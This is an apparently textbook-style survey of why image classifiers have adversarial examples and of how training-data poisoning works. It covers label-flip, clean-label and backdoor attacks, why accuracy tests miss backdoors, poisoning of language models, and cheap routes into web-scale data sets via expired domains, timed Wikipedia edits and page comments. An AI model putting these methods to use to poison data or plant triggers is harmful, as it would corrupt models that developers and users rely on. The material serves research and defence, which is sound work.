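If the theory is right, an adversarial change that makes a network classify a dog as a cat adds genuine evidence of cats to the image, so another network should be able to learn about cats from altered pictures of dogs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class at random, computed a small change that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. A person looking at the new training set would see a dog labelled "cat", a ship labelled "frog" and so on. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original images and 10 percent for guessing.

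In a follow-up analysis, Goh found that a small part of the accuracy could come from visible information that had leaked into the random labels. Such a leak is a harder way to explain the results of a second version of the experiment, in which the target label depended on the true class. Every dog might be labelled "cat", for example, and every cat "deer". The visible features were now consistently paired with the wrong class during training, so a network that relied on them would fail on ordinary photographs. The network trained on these labels still classified 43.7 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. On a subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9 percent with random targets and 64.4 percent with targets that depended on the true class.

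Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it had to the original. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a network with good accuracy on unaltered images and considerable robustness. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training algorithm.

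The theory also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often work on another, because separate networks learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images also misclassified the original network's adversarial examples most often when trained in the ordinary way.

However, some adversarial examples don't work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Daniely (2025) proves in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that several kinds of network with random parameters can have adversarial examples before they have learned any features. In the simplest case, where every unit in the first layer receives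 all d input numbers, a change on the order of 1/√d of the input's length is usually enough to flip the output.

Ilyas and colleagues claim that non-robust features will keep networks vulnerable unless something in training discourages their use, and the relabelling experiments support this well. They don't claim that such features are the only cause of adversarial examples.

### Errors are never far away in many dimensions

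A third explanation is that a few ordinary errors are enough to produce adversarial examples, without any particular flaw in the network. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial task. The classifier had to identify which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point was on. Half the points were on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3.

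A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on another 20 million test points. But a gradient-based search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem explains how errors can be both extremely rare and close to almost everything. If a classifier must make some errors on the inner sphere, it can keep them farthest from most points by gathering them in a single cap around one pole. In many dimensions, though, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever pole one picks. A cap that covers just 1 percent of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and so it comes close to most other points. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

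Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 percent gives a distance of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises it to 0.21.

The bound holds for any classifier on this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and the measured distances were close to the limit. They searched only on the sphere, so the errors they found were possible data points. This counts against any account, such as boundary tilting, that places all adversarial examples outside the region where data occur.

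Adversarial examples can also be eliminated on this task. One of the three designs was a simple network that squares its inputs, so its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. Given unlimited fresh data, it learned a boundary that lay entirely between the two spheres, so it made no errors. With a million training points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but its ellipsoid cut through a sphere along most of its axes. When Gilmer and colleagues started ordinary training from a perfect boundary, the average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

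Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. On the spheres, a classifier can become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors, but adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust even though it usually lowers their accuracy on unmodified images. Paiton and colleagues likewise found that the distance to the decision boundary depended much more on the training method than on test accuracy.

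Other theorems go further and imply that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions, even for a perfect classifier, if each class is spread widely enough over the input space. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) checked this condition on three image collections: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures made by ten image generators. They estimated the volume of a box containing all the images of a class and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose. The estimate is rough because some classes had only a few hundred photographs, from which they produced tens of thousands of altered copies. For classes this compact, the theorem's lower bound on the share of vulnerable images is negative, so it doesn't guarantee that any are vulnerable.

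Higher resolution made attacks easier in experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. They shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution. They measured the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 to 400 pixels, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution fell about sixfold for food images and more than twentyfold for generated images.

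The choice of measure matters because the largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest. Their tables imply that the total straight-line distance rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7 for the most robust networks. It would have risen by a factor of 6.25 if the change per pixel had stayed constant, as it roughly did for Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits. Higher resolution therefore helps an attacker of a deep network in a way that it didn't with those linear classifiers.

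Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the reason is geometry, the structure of real images or the design of the networks. A shortage of data could also have contributed, because the number of training images in their experiment stayed the same while the number of pixels grew.

### Too little data or computation

There may be enough data to train an accurate classifier but not a robust one. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues prove this for a simple model with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers, made by adding random noise to the average for its class, and one class's average is the negative of the other's.

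Suppose each example has 10,000 numbers, each with a class average of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner who sees one labelled example can use its numbers as the weights of a linear classifier, flipping the signs if the example came from the second class. Each weight is mostly noise, but the small correct parts add up. The score for a new example is about 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

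An attacker who can move every number by up to 0.5 can exploit both the correct part of the weights and the noise in them. This shifts the score by half the total size of the weights, or about 20,300, so the classifier is almost always wrong. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 1, and the attacker can shift the score by only about 5,800. The remaining margin of 4,200 is about six standard deviations, so the attack almost never works.

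According to *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a classifier in this model needs at least on the order of √d examples to be robust, although one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. This lower bound applies to every learning method, not just averaging. It predicts that more data will make classifiers more robust if training makes use of it. Some of the most robust networks for classifying photographs are trained on large numbers of extra generated images, which is consistent with this prediction.

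The sphere experiments show that more data may not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. Training on unlimited data eliminated them for the ellipsoid network, but a more conventional network still had them after training on 50 million fresh points. We also can't use the Gaussian model to calculate how many photographs would be enough, because photographs don't consist of an average image plus independent noise.

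Computation may be a separate obstacle. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues described learning problems in which, by Daniely's summary, robust training takes more computation than ordinary training. A robust classifier could then exist, and the data could be sufficient to identify it, but finding it could take too long to be practical. This has been proved possible for constructed problems, but not for recognising photographs.

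### The images a network is sure about

The most recent of the five explanations focuses on the images a network accepts rather than its training data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class such as "cat" as the set of all possible images to which the network gives at least a certain probability, usually 90 percent, of belonging to that class. They propose that each manifold fills so much of the space of images that every image is close to the manifold for every class.

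To sample the set, they started from an image of random noise and followed the gradient of the probability of "cat" until it passed the threshold. They repeated this many times and estimated the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The *participation ratio* counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the collection's principal directions, it is

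(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

This equals 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, since these distances become almost equal in high dimensions. It gives only a lower bound here, because an accurate figure would need an impossibly large number of samples.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network with 94.78 percent clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio of the confident set was about 3,060, and the second estimate of its dimension was at least 500. For real photographs of a single class, the two estimates were about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 numbers, the gap was wider, with a participation ratio above 130,000 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model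 that matches pictures to captions, and got about the same dimension for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

They use a toy model to connect dimension to vulnerability. Replace the confident set with a solid ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a D-dimensional space whose coordinates run from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

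(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which adds 1/6. The second covers the directions it does extend in, and vanishes if the ellipsoid is large enough. With D = 3,072, the first term is 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In simulations with large ellipsoids, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d rose to its maximum.

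Size matters as much as dimension in this formula. If R is close to zero, the two terms add up to D/6 whatever the value of d, so a tiny set is far from most points even if it extends in every direction. Salvatore and colleagues chose radii that gave the full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the volume they had estimated for a real network's confident set. The model shows that a large, high-dimensional set must be close to most points, but not that dimension alone makes a network vulnerable.

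They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0 to more than 70 percent. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional confident sets, and lower-dimensional sets were farther from random images. Searches that started from photographs gave similar distances. The participation ratio was still about 250 in the most robust networks, but samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes had begun to look like horses, dogs and deer.

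These are correlations, and the sampling method may account for part of them. Each search starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops near its starting point and the sample is still mostly noise. The collected samples will then have a high dimension, whatever the shape of the full confident set, so dimension and distance are not independent measurements. Adversarial training could also cause both the lower dimension and the robustness without one causing the other.

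A better test would be to train networks to have smaller or lower-dimensional confident sets and see whether they became robust. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) tried something related. They trained a network one layer at a time so that its internal responses were similar for images of the same class and further apart for images of different classes. The network resisted attacks better than one trained in the usual way. But they shaped internal responses, not the set of accepted images. Their main tests also used small greyscale images with random noise and the one-step gradient attack, which can make a network look more robust than it is.

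### Which explanations fit together, and what could be fixed

Several of the explanations describe different parts of the same process. Near-linear behaviour explains how many small changes combine, and non-robust features help explain why a network is sensitive to them. The shortage of data fits both, because in the Gaussian model the attacker exploits noise that a linear classifier has mistaken for signal. Gilmer and colleagues also consider their results consistent with those of Schmidt and colleagues, since enough data and a suitable network removed the errors on the spheres.

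Other explanations conflict, at least if each is meant to cover every case. Boundary tilting attributes the weakness to directions that don't help with classification, while Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to directions that do. The relabelling experiment shows that many adversarial changes carry useful information, but Nakkiran's examples show that some don't. Adversarial examples can't sit in isolated pockets if networks behave almost linearly, and the measurements by Paiton and colleagues favour broad regions. Salvatore and colleagues disagree with the older geometric work about which dimension matters. They argue that it is the dimension of the set of images a network accepts, which training can change, rather than the number of pixels or the dimension of the data.

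None of the five implies that image classifiers must always have adversarial examples. The theorems that come closest assume that classes are widely spread, but the image classes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured are compact. Compactness makes robustness possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody has been able to check whether they are for photographs.

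Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the cause is linearity, more strongly nonlinear networks should help, but Goodfellow and colleagues found the ones they tried hard to train. If the cause is a tilted decision boundary, better regularisation should remove the strongest adversarial examples that result. Removing non-robust features means giving up information that helps on ordinary photographs, which may be one reason robust training reduces accuracy. Shortages of data and computation can be reduced, though by an unknown amount. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, a network must learn to reject almost all the meaningless images it now accepts, and even the most robust networks they tested accept far too many.

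## Kinds of training-data poisoning and how each works

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. An attacker may be able to do this even when they can't change the inputs the model receives in use. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known attack dates from 2006, when researchers generated network traffic that misled a program for recognising computer worms. Later attackers have had three main aims: to make a model worse in general, to change its answer on one chosen input, or to plant a backdoor. A check that detects a general decline in the model's performance can miss the other two kinds of attack.

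### Poison, mistakes and tampering

Poisoned data can look just like bad data. *Label noise* means wrong labels in a data set, whatever their cause. An annotator might mislabel a few photographs by accident, or an attacker might change the same labels on purpose, which is poisoning. Training treats both identically, but accidental errors often cancel out at least partly, while an attacker chooses errors that reinforce each other.

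In *biased sampling*, the data set doesn't represent the inputs the model will receive, even if every example is correct. A set of road photographs from a single summer is biased in this way.

In *model poisoning*, the attacker alters the model's parameters or the program that trains it, rather than the training data, and hands over the result. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, complain that researchers have used "poisoning" for both data and model attacks, although the two give the attacker very different powers. NIST's main example of model poisoning is federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines their updates. A participant can send in a malicious update without poisoning any examples, so inspecting the training data would not reveal the attack.

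### A boundary that five examples can move

A simple classifier shows the difference between these cases. It assigns each number to class A or class B, whichever has the nearer mean, so training it only requires computing two averages. Class A has 100 examples with a mean of 0, and class B has 100 with a mean of 10. The decision boundary is at 5, halfway between the two means.

An attacker now adds five examples with the value 100 and the label A. The mean of class A rises to 500/105, or 4.76, and the boundary moves to 7.38, so the classifier labels B inputs between 5 and 7.38 as A. If the values in class B follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the share of B inputs it misclassifies rises from 0.6 to 9.5 percent.

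Suppose the system has a range check that caps every input at 15. The same five examples then raise the mean of class A to only 75/105, or 0.71, and the boundary moves to 5.36. The classifier gets 1.0 percent of B inputs wrong. The check reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it, because 15 is a permitted value and the check doesn't test whether the label is correct. An attacker can also overcome the cap by adding more examples, since 47 examples at 15 move the boundary as far as five at 100. Without the cap, a single example at 481 would move it that far.

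Accidental label noise may do no harm here. If someone mislabels five A examples at 0 as B and five B examples at 10 as A, the means become 0.5 and 9.5, but the boundary stays at 5.

Biased sampling can do more damage. Suppose half of class A's examples are at −2 and half at 2, and whoever collects the data misses the ones at −2. The mean of class A is then 2 and the boundary is 6, although every example is genuine. An attacker who deletes the fifty examples at −2 gets the same result.

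### Three aims

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classifies poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants. *Indiscriminate* poisoning lowers overall accuracy, *targeted* poisoning changes the answer on one or a few chosen inputs, and *backdoor* poisoning makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever an input contains a signal the attacker chose, called a *trigger*. In images, a trigger can be a small patch, a faint pattern blended into the whole picture, or a real object such as a pair of sunglasses.

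Indiscriminate and targeted attackers only need to change the training data, while a backdoor attacker also has to put the trigger into an input. Targeted poisoning therefore suits cases where the attacker cannot control the input, such as a competitor's email to a customer.

Some attacks fall between these categories. NIST describes subpopulation attacks, which cause errors on a group of similar inputs but not on the rest. Cinà and colleagues mention sponge poisoning, which makes a model slower rather than less accurate.

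Attacks also differ in what they do to the labels. In a *label-flip* attack, the attacker changes only the labels of the examples. In a *clean-label* attack, every poisoned example has the label a careful person would give it. Attackers need clean-label methods when somebody else assigns the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing service, but antivirus products then label it as malware or not.

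The usual measure of a backdoor is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If T is the operation that adds the trigger and t is the class the attacker wants, the rate over n test inputs is

(1/n) Σᵢ 1{f(T(xᵢ)) = t}

A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify one specific input, so researchers measure the success rate by repeating the whole attack with many different targets. This rate means little without the model's accuracy on clean inputs, because a model that assigns every input to the attacker's chosen class would have a success rate of 100 percent while misclassifying every clean input from the other classes.

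### Making a classifier worse

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that learns from its users' mail. For each word, it takes the share s of spam messages that contain the word and the share h of legitimate messages that contain it, and computes a score:

s/(s + h)

A score near 1 means the word occurs mostly in spam. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores into one number for the whole message. It labels the message spam if that number is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or below, and unsure if it is in between.

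Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked a spam filter with messages containing tens of thousands of words that also appear in legitimate mail. The messages really are spam, so a user who labels them correctly still helps the attacker. Training the filter on each message raises the spam score of every word in it.

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word occurs in 20 of the legitimate ones and one of the spam ones. Without the adjustment for rare words, its score is 0.05. After 101 attack messages, the word occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. A word that is ten times as common in both kinds of mail also starts at 0.05 but rises only to 0.35. The attack therefore works mainly through the less common words, which were some of the filter's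 best evidence that a message was legitimate.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on a training set of 10,000 real messages, half of them spam. They filled the attack messages with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. Adding 101 such messages, about 1 percent of the training set, made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. Words from an English dictionary worked less well because they don't include slang and common misspellings.

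The 1 percent figure understates the attack's size. Once there were 204 attack messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. A limit on message length would have forced the attacker to send many more messages, much as the cap at 15 does in the nearest-mean example.

The same mechanism can block one particular email. A contractor who wants to block a rival's bid can send the customer spam full of the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. For each of 20 legitimate target messages, Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an original training set of 5,000. Even when the attacker had guessed only 30 percent of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60 percent of the targets.

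The SpamBayes attackers didn't need to calculate anything, because adding more words could only help. For most classifiers, the best poisoned example is harder to find. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, from 2012, showed how to search for it. A *support vector machine* places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible gap between two classes, with a penalty for examples that end up inside the gap or on the wrong side. The attacker wants a point x_c, with a fixed false label y_c, that does the most damage after training:

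maximise over x_c: L_val(θ*(x_c)), where θ*(x_c) = argmin over θ of L_train(θ; D ∪ {(x_c, y_c)})

Here D is the honest training set, L_train is the loss that training minimises, and L_val is the loss on a separate set of honest examples that the attacker holds. Cinà and colleagues call this a *bilevel* problem because one optimisation is nested inside another. Each time the attacker moves the point, the victim's training would produce a different classifier.

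The attack starts by copying an example from one class and giving it the other class's label. It trains the classifier with this point included, works out which small movement of the point would raise L_val fastest, moves the point a little that way, and repeats until the gain becomes negligible. Trying every possible movement would mean retraining the classifier each time. The paper avoids this by showing that the trained solution shifts smoothly as the point moves, as long as each example keeps its position on the edge of the gap, inside it or outside it, so a formula can give the slope of L_val directly.

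The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs the paper shows, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The search always started by flipping one image's label, which did much less damage by itself. As the search went on, a 7 labeled "1" came to look more like a 1.

These results are close to a worst case. The attacker knew the training data, which is usually unrealistic according to the paper, and one image is a large share of a training set of a hundred. Results also varied widely between runs. For a linear classifier like the one tested, the damage can keep growing as the point moves further away, so the experimenters had to limit how far it could move.

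Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower a model's accuracy, so a successful attack tends to show up in standard performance measures, as NIST notes. A victim who notices the drop can go back to an older model.

### Changing one answer with correctly labelled images

Targeted poisoning can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. An attacker who controls the labels can do it easily by adding copies of the target input with the wrong label, which the model memorises. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed how to do it with correct labels.

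Their method, *feature collision*, exploits how a deep network classifies images. The layers before the last turn an image x into a list of numbers, its features, written φ(x). The last layer is a linear classifier that uses only those features. Two images can look quite different to a person and still have nearly the same features.

Suppose the attacker wants the network to call a particular photograph of a fish, t, a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and searches for an image p that looks like b but has the features of t:

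p = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of p towards those of the fish, the second keeps p close to the dog picture, and β sets the balance between them. A person who sees p will correctly label it "dog". To fit that label, training has to move the boundary until the features of p are on the dog side. The fish has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too, although nobody has altered the fish photograph or put it in the training set.

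Before retraining, the network would have classified p as a fish, so p is itself an adversarial example. Training on p with its correct label teaches the network not to make that mistake, but as a side effect the network misclassifies the real fish.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on *transfer learning*, in which engineers adapt an already trained network to a new task. They retrained only the network's last layer, using 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 runs, each of which had a different target and one poisoned image. Average accuracy on the test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5 percent.

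The perfect score depends on the set-up. The last layer took in 2,048 features but had only 1,801 examples to fit, so training could always find weights that gave every example its label, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that an attacker can't generally expect 100 percent success.

The attack became much harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a small network for CIFAR-10. A single poisoned image of a frog failed because the earlier layers adjusted until it again had the features of a frog, and the target, an aeroplane, stayed among the aeroplanes. To stop the network from separating the poison from the target, they made 50 poisoned images from 50 different photographs and blended a faint copy of the target into each one, at up to 30 percent opacity. In 30 trials with birds as targets and dogs as the false class, this worked about 60 percent of the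 time. The blended copy is visible, though often hard to spot in such small pictures.

Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the victim's φ, because different networks compute different features. Knowing φ is plausible when the victim starts from a popular public network, but less so otherwise. The follow-up *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) therefore computes its poisoned images against several networks at once.

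### Planting a backdoor

A targeted attacker has to choose the input before the victim trains the model, but a backdoor lets the attacker choose later, because any input will work once it carries the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers. They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network to a specified design and accepts the trained parameters only if accuracy on a private set of test images is high enough.

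The dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to each copy, gives the copies the label the attacker wants, and trains the network on the originals and copies together. The first experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the trigger was a bright mark in a corner that is always dark in the originals. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of getting one digit labelled as another. The error rate on ordinary digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. With the trigger present, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91 percent of the time.

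Gu and colleagues then turned to traffic signs, using 8,612 photographs of American roads and triggers about the size of a sticky note. The network classified between 90 and 94 percent of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs, depending on the trigger. They also stuck a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence, although this was only one photograph.

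The backdoor partly survived when they adapted the network to Swedish signs, with clean data and new final layers. Accuracy was 74.9 percent on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6 percent on signs with the trigger. For an honestly trained network, the trigger changed accuracy by only 2.5 points. They could widen the gap by directly increasing some of the network's parameters, but that is model poisoning, which someone who can only contribute data couldn't do. Their attacker also controlled the training settings, and had to adjust them in some of the digit experiments.

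A backdoor is more convenient for an attacker than an adversarial example because the attacker doesn't have to compute a new change for each input and can choose an inconspicuous trigger, such as a sticker. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solves the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks ordinarily learn to recognise particular marks and respond to them.

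### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Test accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, and ordinary inputs hardly ever contain the trigger. Suppose a fraction q of them do, by coincidence. If the model's accuracy is a on inputs without the trigger and b on inputs with it, the measured accuracy is

(1 − q)·a + q·b

If a backdoor makes a model fail on every input containing the trigger but doesn't change its accuracy on other inputs, it can lower overall test accuracy by at most the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. In the digit experiments, that share was zero. If one ordinary input in a million contains the trigger, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including even one of them. Collecting more test images of the same kind wouldn't help much, because they would measure the same average accuracy more precisely. Once the model is in use, however, the attacker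 decides how often the trigger appears.

This only works if the network can learn the backdoor without getting worse at its normal task, and networks often have spare capacity. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to only detect the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, they found groups of units near the end that became active only when the trigger was present, while the other units behaved the same with or without it.

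A tester who knew the trigger could add it to a few test images and see the problem at once, but the trigger is hard to guess. Even a patch of three by three grey pixels, with 256 possible shades each, has about 5 × 10²¹ possible versions, and the attacker can put it anywhere in the picture. Defenders have better ways to search for triggers than trying every version, but an ordinary accuracy test doesn't include such a search.

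Checking test accuracy for each class separately can sometimes reveal poisoning that the average hides. With one of the traffic-sign triggers, average accuracy fell only from 90.0 to 87.1 percent, which Gu and colleagues considered close enough to pass, but accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent. A customer who compared each class with a clean network's results might have become suspicious. With another trigger, average accuracy was slightly higher than the clean network's and no class fell by more than 3.6 points, so this check would probably have missed the poisoning.

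Targeted poisoning gets past the test for much the same reason. The targeted input is probably not in the test set, and if it is, it counts as one error among thousands. Indiscriminate poisoning does show up in the test, because it lowers overall accuracy. Cinà and colleagues point out that a dishonest trainer couldn't use it for this reason, since the customer would reject the model.

### From stickers to concepts

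Most early attacks used a fixed mark and a fixed wrong class. Fendley and colleagues found 65 papers on poisoning language models alone, and many of the attacks they describe are less rigid. Early triggers for text were odd words or strings of letters, which stand out to a reader. Later ones include grammatical constructions, writing styles and topics. Some attacks add no trigger and rely on something that already occurs in natural text, such as a mention of a date after a certain point.

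A poisoned classifier can only give a wrong class, but a poisoned language model can summarise the news with a political slant or insult someone. Other attacks make coding assistants suggest insecure code, or make image generators insert a brand's products into pictures. Researchers have poisoned pretraining data, and attackers can also poison the human ratings that developers use in post-training. Further training on clean data removes some backdoors but not others.

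Clean-label poisoning is harder with text than with images, because a change as small as adding the word "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. It also tends to take more poisoned data than poisoning with false labels. Fendley and colleagues cite one method that reached a 90 percent success rate by poisoning 0.145 percent of a data set with false labels, but needed 1.5 percent with correct ones.

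Nearly all of this is laboratory work. NIST lists only a few documented attacks on real systems: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-analysis service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from new data after their release, which let attackers poison them.

Almost every published attack adds or changes data, and Fendley and colleagues consider deleting data a neglected threat. Developers already remove large amounts of text that they judge harmful or unhelpful, so an attacker who could influence those decisions might poison a model without adding or changing any text. Checking the remaining examples one by one wouldn't reveal the attack, because each of them could be genuine.

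## How attackers reach training data and how much they must change

Researchers who study poisoning usually assume that the attacker can change part of the training set, and they then measure the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside help could do this to huge data sets collected from the web. They found two ways to do it, both of which depend on timing.

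### Buying the address of a picture

Some data sets are too big, or too legally awkward, to distribute as files. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of web addresses for about 400 million pictures, each with a caption. Anyone training on the pictures has to download them, perhaps years after the makers compiled the list, and whoever owns an address can put a different picture there in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the people who made the list and the people who train on it see different data.

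An attacker can gain control of training pictures without breaking into anything, by buying lapsed domain names. Website owners rent their names, and when one stops paying, anyone can take over the name and every address under it. Carlini and colleagues looked for lapsed names in ten data sets and added up their prices, starting with the cheapest per picture. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of each data set, which for LAION-400M means about 40,000 pictures. Older data sets contain more lapsed names, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, an attacker could have bought the domain names hosting 0.1 percent of its pictures for under $1,000 in total.

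The captions are part of the list, so the attacker can't change them and must find ones that already suit the attack. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures that had suitable captions, 0.00025 percent of the data set, in their own copy of LAION-400M. All the pictures were on domain names that they could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a model that matches pictures to text. The attack made the model put a chosen picture in the wrong class 60 percent of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90 percent of the time.

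To find out whether anyone still downloads the pictures on these lists, the researchers bought six expired domain names from each data set and counted the requests, answering each one with an error message instead of a picture. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Nobody seems to have used this attack already. The researchers searched two data sets for pictures that had changed when the domain changed owners, and the only clear case was a speculator showing advertisements.

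### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes complete copies of itself, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time rarely ends up in a copy. But an attacker can predict when an article will be copied. Copying the English edition takes most of a day, but the program copies articles in a fixed order and Wikipedia publishes the starting time. An article copied five hours after the start last time will be copied about five hours after the start next time. If an attacker edits the article shortly before then and the edit survives until the article is copied, the false text stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning*.

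They could predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied. About a third of the edits that volunteers undo last for more than an hour, so a well-timed edit would often be copied before it was undone. From these figures, they estimated that such edits could get into the copies of 6.5 percent of English articles. They used old editing records and made no edits themselves, and they expect that editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker below that figure. Many smaller editions are easier targets because the program copies them faster and more predictably. The estimate was higher than for English in 22 of 35 other languages, reaching 25.3 percent in one. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

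### What has changed since

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all the data sets. Six data sets now come with a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if someone swaps the picture. The most popular download program can check these hashes. Three data sets released after the warning still had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem.

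Neither route reaches most of a language model's training data. In Dolma 3, a recent open collection of pretraining data, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents, while 97 percent come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how attackers could reach the Common Crawl data by posting comments on other people's pages.

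They examined 181,857 archived pages and found comments on 3.4 percent. In their saved copies, they replaced the comments with text of their own and ran the pages through the kind of software that developers use to prepare training data. The planted text was still there after text extraction on 71.9 percent of the pages with comments, and 5.5 percent of those pages then got through the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is therefore

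0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final data has to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts fail immediately because the page has no comments. If the attacker tries only pages that do, the same figures give about 6,300.

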